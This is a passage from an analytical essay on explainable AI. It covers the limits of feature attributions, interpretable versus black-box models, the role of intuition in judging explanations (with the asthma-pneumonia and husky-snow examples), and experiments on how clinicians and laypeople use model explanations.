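Suppose two models differ only in how they treat income. Both give our applicant 45 points at £30,000 and would give her 55 at £40,000, the reference income. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it falls by 1 point per £1,000 up to £33,000 and then climbs steeply. Income's attribution is −10 in both models, but a £2,000 raise would increase her score to 47 under the first and lower it to 43 under the second.

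Now suppose that a reader has some rule for deciding from attributions whether the score rises or falls near the applicant's income. Let *sensitivity* be the rule's guaranteed chance of recognising a falling score, and *specificity* its guaranteed chance of recognising a rising one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule with a sensitivity of 80% therefore has a specificity of at most 20%. Anyone can do as well by ignoring the attributions and answering "falling" at random 80% of the time. As in the example, the proof adjusts the model far from the applicant, where the reference inputs lie, without changing its behaviour near her. This makes it possible to construct a model with any given behaviour near her and any given attribution.

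Linear models are an exception, since their attributions do show how they behave. Gradients also give the right answer for small enough changes, and would distinguish the two models in the example. This is consistent with Günther and colleagues' results, because a reader who knows only the gradient doesn't know how small the change must be.

A guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, and attribution methods might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded strongly to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but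 no method did well on images. The image result matters less than it may seem, because each feature was a single pixel and people rarely use saliency maps to predict the effect of brightening one pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead changing the input and running the model again, repeatedly if necessary. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and we want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect 92% of the time for one feature, with no false alarms. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 trials, which a lender could easily run, but an applicant can't run the model at all.

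### Telling the reader the limits

Sullivan thinks the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealisations lie. The theorems indicate that to be in a similar position, an applicant would need to know some limit on how complicated the model is or how fast its output can change, as well as having the explanation.

Suppose her letter includes the rate at which her score rises with income, 1 point per £1,000 at her present income, and a guarantee that this rate changes by at most 0.1 for each further £1,000. She can then work out that an extra £5,000 would raise her score by between 3.75 and 6.25 points. For an extra £20,000 the range is 0 to 40 points, so the explanation is almost useless for a change that large. The guarantee doesn't make the explanation more exact, but it lets her work out how far she can rely on it.

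Explanations seldom come with such a statement. A list of principal reasons, a LIME chart or a heat map usually gives only the result. In those cases, Rudin is right that the reader can't tell where the explanation fails. The idealisation defence doesn't help, because its plausibility depends on readers being able to tell.

An inscrutable neural network's explanations could still carry guarantees like the one in the letter if the network's output changes slowly and smoothly as its input changes. Günther and colleagues mention research on networks trained with a limit on how fast their output can change. Rudin is still partly right, though, because developers must restrict the model while they build it and can't leave explanation until afterwards.

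### What simple models cost

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are necessarily less accurate, above all for tables of meaningful features such as age or income. Her best-known example comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which produced these rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
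- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a secret model that uses more than 130 pieces of information. But this is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that simple rules can match models too complicated to follow. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS, and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it.

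Her work on power failures in New York City is more relevant. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and its most accurate final models were simple.

Fleisher thinks that avoiding neural networks reduces accuracy in visual recognition and translation. Rudin acknowledges that neural networks have brought large gains in vision, but believes that developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

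Such designs are often only partly interpretable. Madsen and colleagues describe *modular networks*, which answer a question through a readable chain of steps, such as finding the relevant items, filtering them and taking the largest number. Each step is itself a neural network, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests. They also point out that many companies lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models. These companies have to choose between basic interpretable models, which may not be competitive, and general-purpose black boxes.

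Simple models also take work to find. CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. The search took less than a minute on the Florida data, but problems of this kind are hard in general. An advantage of short models is that clerks have fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

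Rudin suggests that governments could forbid black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. The milder rule looks easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence missing from the dispute about accuracy.

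The argument from inexactness doesn't apply to a readable model, since the model is its own explanation, but the reasons it gives can still be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The lasso, a common way of fitting a linear model with few features, is an extreme case because it may keep one of two nearly identical features and drop the other. A lender could retrain a readable model on slightly different data and find that savings had replaced income as the main reason for refusals.

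The Florida rules predict arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record. Readers can see this in the rules without using LIME, but they can't determine from the rules alone whether a court may keep a man in custody because of his age and sex.

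## Intuition as the step from description to judgement

Most people who read the Florida rules react immediately. Some find it sensible to predict arrest for a man of 19, since young men get into more trouble, and others find it outrageous. Readers supply both the reason and the verdict, because the rules contain neither. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually judge machine-learning models by intuition in this way, and that intuition fails for many of the patterns that make machine learning worth using.

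### Inscrutable and nonintuitive

Selbst and Barocas separate two complaints people may have when they say an algorithm's decision makes no sense: that nobody can follow the rule, or that nobody can see the point of it. A model that nobody can follow, such as the network with 941 weights, is inscrutable. A rule is *nonintuitive* when a person can follow it but can't tell a sensible story about why it holds. They avoid "counterintuitive", which suggests the opposite of what people expect, and "unintuitive", which suggests a surprise that becomes clear once explained, because people have no idea what to expect from a nonintuitive rule.

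The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. The rule "show boots to pear eaters" would be very easy to follow but still baffling.

In 1980, Winnie Taylor described a real credit-scoring system that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months. They got 30 points between six months and 1 year 5 months, then 27 points until 3 years 5 months, and didn't reach 39 again until they had stayed seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas cite the system as an example of complexity, because the points fall and rise in jumps. A clerk with the table could look up anybody's points in seconds, but would find it much harder to see why somebody who moved in last month is a better risk than somebody who has been there for three years.

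### The argument

Selbst and Barocas argue roughly as follows:

1. People want an explanation of a model so that they can judge whether its decisions rest on an acceptable basis.
2. An explanation gives the rule, but not the reason why it is the rule.
3. Readers supply the reason from intuition, usually without noticing.
4. Intuition can settle cases where a rule is plainly sensible or plainly mistaken, but not cases where it is merely strange.
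5. People value machine learning largely because it finds patterns they would not have expected.
6. So an explanation of a model, however accurate and readable, is often not enough to show whether the model's basis for deciding is justified.

This conclusion is fairly modest, since explanations can still be useful and a strange pattern may be sound. Selbst and Barocas think people also need to know how and why the developers built the model as they did, so they want developers to document this.

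People also want explanations for other reasons, such as getting a different result next time or being treated with respect, and Selbst and Barocas set these aside. Zerilli holds that most research aims to help people judge decisions, but he cites Selbst and Barocas for this, so his view isn't independent support. The argument depends only on the narrower claim that regulators, doctors and others sometimes want explanations to help them judge decisions, which is hard to dispute.

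Many explanations do not give the rule. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that when a bank uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, longer working hours can get an applicant a loan while even longer hours would not. An applicant who learns only that longer hours would have got her the loan will naturally assume that even longer hours would too. Readers therefore use intuition to fill in the rule as well as the reason for it, so the problem is worse than the argument assumes.

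The other premises depend more on what happens in particular cases.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could interpret. A simpler system trained on the same data produced a list of rules, including one that predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

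*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually put these patients straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their death rate.

The project decided against using the neural network on patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others like it that nobody could see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to data on 14,199 patients. It adds up one graph for each feature and a few more for pairs of features:

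log-odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

A fever above 41.5 °C, for example, adds at least one point, raising a patient's risk of death from 10% to about 23%. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could find the graph and redraw it.

Selbst and Barocas use asthma as a case where intuition works, and call the pattern "obviously wrong" to anyone who knows a little about asthma and pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes it as "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer that wants to forecast its costs should keep the pattern, because asthma patients will go on getting fast treatment. A hospital deciding whom to admit has to remove it. Intuition was enough to notice that the pattern was odd, but judging it also required knowing how hospitals treat asthma and what the predictions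 were for, and neither fact is in the model.

Even the reason for the pattern is less certain than retellings suggest. The 2015 paper mentions only intensive care. In Caruana's 2017 account, the doctors thought about the rule and said that asthma patients *probably* went straight into hospital and *probably* noticed breathing trouble sooner. Selbst and Barocas state both explanations as fact. The story is very plausible, but none of these accounts includes a measurement of how much each factor contributed.

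Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the model's predictions had depended on whether a patient had skin cancer. They think that it would be wrong to dismiss this as a quirk of the data, but that even an expert would have no story to explain it. The second claim seems doubtful, because a doctor who had just heard about the asthma case could easily suggest that skin cancer patients have regular check-ups, so somebody spots their pneumonia early. The trouble with strange patterns may be that people find too many stories to explain them, and nothing in the model shows which story is right.

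The graph for age is a similar case, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues offer only tentative explanations. The first jump might come from retirement, and the second from doctors who treat the very old differently or from a flaw in the model. They suspect that the drop is an accident of having so few patients that old, but add that people who live past 100 may have unusually good genes.

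They had more success with a graph for heart rate, which showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. This seemed intuitively wrong, so they checked the data and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because normal rates had been entered as 0.

### A husky in the snow

The other famous example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, on features from an early layer of a neural network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Selbst and Barocas instead describe it as a deep-learning model whose reliance on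 the background Ribeiro and colleagues discovered by using LIME.

They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| Students (of 27) | Before | After |
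|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

The explanations seem to have helped a lot, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without the explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

Selbst and Barocas think the example persuades people partly because people can tell a story about how the mistake arose, that wolves tend to live in snowy places. They add that the story may not be true. It is false for this classifier, since the snow was there only because the researchers had chosen photographs that included it. The students who rejected the classifier were still right, because they needed to know only that a wolf without snow is still a wolf. A reader can therefore sometimes reach a sound verdict with the wrong reason, or with none, and the argument doesn't allow for this.

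In a footnote, Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about the example, they disagreed about which animal had stood in the snow and had to look it up. They think this suggests that the story would have been just as compelling with the animals swapped. Huskies pull sledges, so people associate them with snow too. A story that fits a result and its opposite equally well is no evidence for either. The mix-up concerns only two people's memories, and the classifier is still flawed because snow is a poor cue for both animals. But the mix-up is a good reason to distrust the feeling of understanding why a pattern exists.

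### Web browsers and pop songs

People can come up with such stories very quickly. Cornerstone OnDemand, which sells recruitment software, analysed about 50,000 people who took its online job assessment and then got jobs in customer service or sales. Those who took it in a browser that didn't come with their computer, such as Firefox or Chrome, stayed in their jobs about 15% longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer, according to Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015). Michael Housman, the company's chief analytics officer, said the research had found nothing to suggest a cause. He then offered the explanation that people who install a browser are informed consumers who make active choices.

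If the result had been the opposite, he could have said that people who keep the browser they are given also stay in their jobs.

The article's writer thinks it "would be silly" to reject an applicant over a browser. But the same data showed that people with "boozy" or "sexy" in their email addresses made worse employees, and the writer is happy to judge them immediately. Both findings are only correlations from one company, but the second fits what the writer already believed. Housman objected to using browsers in hiring for a different reason: people would find it too intrusive, even if the pattern were proved real.

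Musical taste comes from Grimmelmann and Westreich, in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, an imaginary court judgment set in a city of talking animals. The police department there predicts applicants' job performance from thousands of facts, including their favourite pop song. For an applicant who otherwise matches a certain officer, preferring the song "Try Everything" adds 1.8 points to the prediction. The model doesn't receive an applicant's species, but since the department adopted it, nearly everyone hired has been a carnivore. The judgment gives figures for four officers:

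| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores do predict performance. Officers who score 150 have an average performance of 150, and those who score 100 have an average of 100. But the score contains no information beyond diet. With a threshold of 120, the department would hire Bert and turn down Charles, who is the better officer. The songs and other facts may have allowed the model to reconstruct the information the department had deleted.

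Grimmelmann and Westreich's court rules that the department must show why the model works. Selbst and Barocas object that this makes a model's legitimacy depend on whether someone can tell a story about it. Musical taste, for example, might reflect some unknown trait that affects job performance and has nothing to do with the protected group. The objection isn't entirely fair, because the court considers such a trait. It suggests that up-tempo songs might motivate officers to exercise, and it would accept "empirically validated evidence" that they do. But the objection still applies if the trait exists and nobody can identify it, because the employer then loses a valid model.

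In the table, Amy and Charles have the same score although their performance differs by 100 points, and the same is true of Bert and Denise. If a model's scores also predicted performance among herbivores alone and among carnivores alone, the model would have to be measuring something besides diet. An employer could test for this without knowing what else the model was measuring.

### Keep it or throw it out?

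Anyone who finds a strange pattern in a model must decide whether to keep it. Selbst and Barocas point out that the technical and legal examples use opposite default rules. In the technical examples, asthma and snow, people remove patterns that are plainly wrong and keep the rest. Grimmelmann and Westreich would instead discard any pattern that isn't plainly right unless the employer can defend it, as would the law professor Pauline Kim, who discusses the browser study.

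The first rule risks keeping flukes and stand-ins for protected groups, and the second risks losing valid patterns. Suppose a model contains 40 strange patterns, of which 30 are valid and 10 are not. Keeping them all lets in 10 bad ones, and discarding them all loses 30 good ones. If a bad pattern does harm h and a good one brings benefit b, it is better to discard them all when

10h > 30b

that is, when a bad pattern does more than three times as much harm as a good one does good. But nobody can tell from the model that the split is 30 to 10, and intuition doesn't provide the figure either. Both rules also let through any pattern that looks plainly right and isn't.

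The benefit may be small. Doctors on the pneumonia project had divided measurements such as age into ranges that made medical sense. When Caruana and colleagues let the data determine the shape of each graph instead, the chance that the model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived rose by only about one percentage point. But on another pneumonia dataset, the old neural network had scored nine points higher than logistic regression on the same measure. Some of these gains must come from patterns that nobody would find strange, so they don't show how much the strange ones help. The claim that machine learning is valuable mainly for its surprises probably holds for only some tasks.

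It also matters whom a mistake harms. Wrongly keeping a pattern harms rejected applicants, while wrongly discarding one harms the employer, who chose the model and has the data to study it. For this reason, Grimmelmann and Westreich place the burden on the employer, but only when the model disadvantages a protected group. In those cases, their rule seems the better one for hiring.

The doctors and computer scientists were also less permissive than the contrast suggests. They gave up a neural network because of patterns they feared it contained but had not confirmed.

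Kim has since argued for more than a rule about individual patterns. According to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), she thinks fair algorithmic decisions will require both anti-discrimination law and broader systems for overseeing algorithms.

### Common sense and its faults

A model learns only from its training data, whereas people know a great deal about the world that never gets into a dataset. Selbst and Barocas recognize this knowledge as a strength of intuition. They compare intuition with *face validity* in the social sciences, the sense that a measure is credible because it fits what researchers already know. Social scientists trust a model less, or examine it more closely, when it relies on seemingly irrelevant variables. People can also use intuition to come up with rival explanations, which they can then debate.

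There is experimental evidence that common sense can identify the better model when a standard test does not. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" was right on 94% of held-out posts, compared with 88.6% for a version trained after Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words. On web pages from other sources, the original was right only 57.3% of the time and the cleaned version 69%. Anyone who relied on the held-out results would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, were good at choosing the better one after seeing short lists of important words.

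In a second experiment, people deleted words they thought the classifier should not use. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifier did much better on the outside pages. People could do this because most of them know roughly which words have to do with religion.

Intuition can also improve with experience. Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. Someone who has seen many such graphs will have a better idea than a newcomer of what to check when risk jumps near 65. Whether a rule is nonintuitive therefore depends partly on the reader's experience.

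But intuition can lead people to reject valid models because they are unfamiliar and accept false findings because they fit what they already believe. Psychologists call the second habit *confirmation bias*. People also readily invent *just-so stories*, which explain the facts without evidence that the explanation is true. Both habits make it easy to accept a familiar rule without checking it. If a lender deducts points for a short time in a job, for example, most readers will find that sensible and never ask whether default rates support it.

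Some designers now want explanations to rely more on intuition. *SketchXplain* (2026), a method that explains image classifiers with sketches, is designed to produce explanations that are simple, quick to understand and coherent with people's "beliefs, evidence and hypotheses". This is meant to reduce misinterpretation, and a simple sketch may well do that. But when someone is checking a model, the useful part of an explanation is often the part that conflicts with their beliefs, such as the snow behind the wolf. A designer who rewards explanations for agreeing with beliefs risks removing that part.

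### Would causes be enough?

Some critics blame these problems on correlation, and want models to use only features that cause the outcome. The causal mechanism would then explain why a rule holds, so nobody would have to guess. This would have helped in the pneumonia example, because asthma doesn't protect patients, and a model built on causes would have based its lower risk estimate on their treatment instead.

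Selbst and Barocas reply that causes can be as strange as correlations. What a person does may depend on mood, sleep, food and many other things, and a careful experiment can reveal causes nobody would have guessed. In their view, a causal model's only advantage would be more reliable predictions. I think this understates its value. The asthma pattern predicted deaths well as long as hospitals treated asthma patients as before, and would have failed as soon as a hospital began sending them home. Somebody who knows the mechanism can foresee that failure.

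A search for causes relies on intuition from the start. Almost any earlier event could be a cause, so researchers use what they already know to decide which ones to consider. Caruana and colleagues warn that people will be inclined to read the graphs from their readable models causally, although a graph can change when somebody adds another feature and retrains the model.

Knowing the cause behind a model's rule also does not settle whether the rule is acceptable. If a lender proved that leaving work to nurse a parent causes borrowers to miss payments, people could still disagree about whether a lender should be allowed to take points off for it.

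## What readers add to an explanation

A reader who knows nothing about the task is less able to judge a model than one whose intuition can mislead her. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that under certain assumptions, an explanation can help a reader without such knowledge predict the model's output but not tell whether it is wrong.

They distinguish three facts about any input x. For the newsgroup classifier, these would be:

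- the *true label*, y = f(x), which is the post's actual topic
- the *model's label*, ŷ = g(x), which is the model's answer
- the *error*, z, which is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match

When there are only two possible labels, anyone who knows the model's label (ŷ) and whether it is wrong (z) can work out the true label (y). For example, if the model labels a post "atheism" and that label is wrong, the post is about Christianity.

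Chen and colleagues measure a person's understanding by how often she guesses each of these facts correctly. They reviewed 32 experiments on explanations and could fit every numerical measure of understanding in them into this scheme.

### An alien sorting texts

The first theorem applies when the person can't see the model's label. An explanation computed from the model can then improve her guess. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If explanations mark the word "basketball" as important for the label "sport", the alien can learn that the model tends to answer "sport" when that string of symbols appears.

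The second theorem applies when the person can see the model's label. An explanation computed from the model alone then can't help her guess the true label or the model's error any better than she could from the label she sees. The alien sees the label "sport" and the highlighted "basketball", but doesn't know whether texts containing that string are about sport.

The proof treats two kinds of task separately. In an *emulation* task, such as recognising objects in photographs, people already know the right answers. They only have to compare the model's label with their own, so the explanation adds nothing in that case. In a *discovery* task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, they don't know the answers. The explanation E depends only on the input and the model, so for anyone who has both,

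P(y | x, g, E) = P(y | x, g)

Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's label is the best guess anyone could extract from the model. A person who knows nothing else about the task therefore can't do better than to accept every label. So in discovery tasks, a person working with a model can outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the person brings some knowledge of the task.

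Suppose the newsgroup classifier labels 100 posts and gets 80 right. For 30 of the posts, the explanation gives "Posting" as the main reason, and the model is right about only 15 of them. It is right about 65 of the other 70. The alien and a human reader see the same explanations. The alien accepts every label and scores 80. The human, who would get 90% right on her own, knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, so she labels those 30 posts herself and gets 27 right. She accepts the model's labels for the other 70 and scores 92 in total, more than she or the model would have scored alone.

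### What the proof assumes

The theorems follow quickly from their assumptions, and the assumptions don't always hold.

An explanation can include information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting error rates with it. For example, an explanation of a model that detects fake hotel reviews could include the fact that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word. If the alien learned that labels based on "Posting" are right only half the time, it still couldn't read the posts, but it would know which 30 to pass to someone who can. A developer needs posts with known topics to calculate that rate, so the knowledge of the task now comes from the developer.

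The model's label also might not match its own calculation. Suppose a software fault reverses some of the lender's labels after the model has added up the points. If an explanation lists contributions totaling 70, and approval requires 60, someone who knew only arithmetic and the threshold could see that the label "refuse" was a mistake.

A best guess can also be barely better than a coin toss. One applicant might pass the threshold by 1 point and another by 40. "Approve" could be the best guess for both, but an explanation that includes the margin would help a reader who knows that models make more mistakes in close cases, even if that reader knows nothing about loans. The second theorem therefore seems secure for yes-or-no verdicts on whether a label is wrong, but less secure for judgements of how likely an error is.

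Readers don't always make good use of such information. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's blood cell classifications and their uncertainty scores. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to wrong classifications. Explanations of the uncertainty then reduced their confidence in wrong classifications that had high uncertainty scores, but wrong classifications with low scores are a harder case.

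Finally, the theorems cover one case at a time. A developer who knows the right answers can spot a wrong label without an explanation, but explanations of many posts can show her that the mistakes come from the word "Posting". Chen and colleagues argue that a reader without knowledge of the task still can't learn about anything other than the model from many explanations, because everything she sees comes from the model. A loan officer who later hears which borrowers defaulted would be better able to judge the model, because that information comes from outside it.

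Readers can also learn about the task by working out the reason behind a strange explanation. The highlighted word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review partly because people who invent a hotel stay are less likely to mention details such as a particular street.

Because "intuition" here covers any relevant knowledge of the task, the second theorem would be hard to disprove by experiment. Whenever an explanation helped, someone could reply that the reader must have known something relevant. The theorem is more useful as a reason to ask what readers knew in experiments where explanations helped.

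### Relevance and direction

Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that readers can use to spot errors. One is *relevance*, or whether a feature should matter at all. The other is what they call *mechanism*, which in simple cases means whether the feature's effect runs in the right direction. For example, most people would suspect a mistake if a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend because he was well educated.

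Many explanations show which features mattered but not the direction of their effects. Our applicant's refusal letter lists "length of employment" without saying whether five years was too short or too long. She will assume it was too short, but the letter would read the same if a fault in the training data had made long employment count against her.

To test both kinds of knowledge, Chen and colleagues recruited 242 Americans online and asked them to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Each participant judged eight invented profiles, which described either a person in their twenties with a master's degree or a person in their late forties who had only been to middle school. Participants also saw a prediction and the feature it was based on, both of which the researchers had made up and presented as coming from an AI model.

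Of the 136 people in the regular group, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often these 70 agreed with the model. The examples are for the young graduates, and the older people's profiles mirrored them.

| Prediction for a young graduate | Feature named | Relevance | Direction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | education | fits | fits | 90.7% |
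| Over $50,000 | age | conflicts | conflicts | 83.6% |
| Under $50,000 | age | conflicts | fits | 25.0% |
| Under $50,000 | education | fits | conflicts | 22.1% |

The low figures are weak evidence about explanations, because these participants would probably have expected the graduate to earn more anyway. Only the top two rows compare different explanations of the same prediction, and they differ by 7 points. Readers therefore responded to whether an explanation made sense to them, but the prediction itself mattered far more. The invented profiles had no true incomes, so the experiment measured agreement but could not show whether people caught mistakes.

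Another 106 participants saw the features only as "feature A" and "feature B", so, somewhat like the alien, they had few intuitions to draw on. Chen and colleagues report that this group agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% in the regular group, and conclude that people without intuitions defer to the model. But their appendix gives the anonymised group's agreement rate as only 39% to 49%, depending on the type of profile, with an average of 45%. The two sets of figures can't both be right, so the conclusion needs other evidence.

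### Highlighted words as reasons

When a person underlines words in a text to justify her verdict, we assume those words persuaded her. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that readers make the same assumption about the words a model highlights. They call this *social attribution* and compare it to a 1944 experiment in which people saw emotions and intentions in moving shapes.

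Some systems label a text in two steps. A *selector* highlights some of the words, and a *predictor* then chooses a label from those words alone. Researchers accepted these highlights as faithful explanations because no other words reach the predictor.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example, a selector highlights words in a film review and a predictor labels the review from those words alone. Given "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", the system highlights "disappointed" and labels the review negative. The selector has learned that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", but its developers trained it to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed" whenever "Iran" has already determined the label. The highlight is faithful in the accepted sense,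 because the predictor sees only "disappointed". But a reader will think the system made an innocent mistake about that one word, when changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the label.

The selector could even pass on its decision through the position of the highlight, for example by highlighting the start of a text for one label and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether positions contain such information by training a separate classifier to guess a system's labels from the pattern of highlighting alone. On film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, where guessing would give 50%. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the pattern, but nothing in the systems' design prevented it.

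Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model labels the full text before the selector picks any words. A final check then tests each highlight for sufficiency by confirming that the model gives the same label when it sees only those words. A reader can then safely treat the highlighted words as evidence for the label, which is all that Jacovi and Goldberg promise, but she can still be wrong if she takes them for the model's whole reason. For example, "disappointed" would pass the check if it produced a negative label by itself, even if "Iran" had determined the label for the full review.

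Some readers respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which participants reported about as much trust when given explanations with no real content as when given genuine ones. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) have a similar worry about the step-by-step text that language models produce, in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*.

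### Does expertise protect readers?

Experts can apply their knowledge of which features are relevant to an explanation that doesn't describe the model, although the same knowledge should make them the best at spotting a bad model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students heat maps for X-rays and butterfly photographs. The researchers had drawn the heat maps themselves, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt the models, and rated each from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

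Each heat map marked either the right part of the image or an irrelevant part. It also came with a fidelity score, either very high or very low.

Doctors who could tell the two lung conditions apart rated a model 1.81 points higher when a high-fidelity map marked the right part of the lung. When fidelity was low, the right location still added 1.11 points. This second increase is hard to justify, because a map with a fidelity of about 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, wherever its bright patch lies. Fidelity had no statistically significant effect on the doctors' ratings.

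The students reacted the same way after learning which wing markings distinguish male from female monarch butterflies. They gave models 1.5 points more for marking the right place when fidelity was high and 1.05 points more when it was low. The habit therefore seems to come from knowing the subject, not from medical training.

The evidence is weak for Han and colleagues' further conclusion that laypeople base their trust on fidelity. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant, and on X-rays, high fidelity raised the students' ratings by just 0.32 and 0.09 points.

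### Heat maps and a biased model

The doctors in that study at least noticed when a heat map marked the wrong place. In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this kind of knowledge protects patients. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

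Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then saw predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%.

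| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even 7.2 points is less than two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

The clinicians presumably knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. Some heat maps highlighted bone density, but a heat map shows only a location. To find the fault, a clinician had to realise that the bright area represented bone density and that low density was a sign of the patient's age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

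The question people were asked probably mattered too. Han and colleagues asked people to judge a model using maps drawn to be clearly right or wrong, while Jabbour's clinicians had to diagnose a patient and had much else to read.

### When explanations helped

In the radiology experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists who saw saliency maps were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. They knew what a lung lesion looks like, so they could judge for themselves whether the marked spot showed one.

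Readers may benefit most from an explanation when they know enough to check a suggestion but might not have thought of it themselves. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

Other successes are harder to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from an experiment in which all the advice was correct, so anything that made people trust the model more would have improved their results, regardless of their medical knowledge.

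A better test includes both correct and incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes one such study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, wrong predictions of genetic syndromes lowered participants' confidence by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without them, but both figures were very uncertain.

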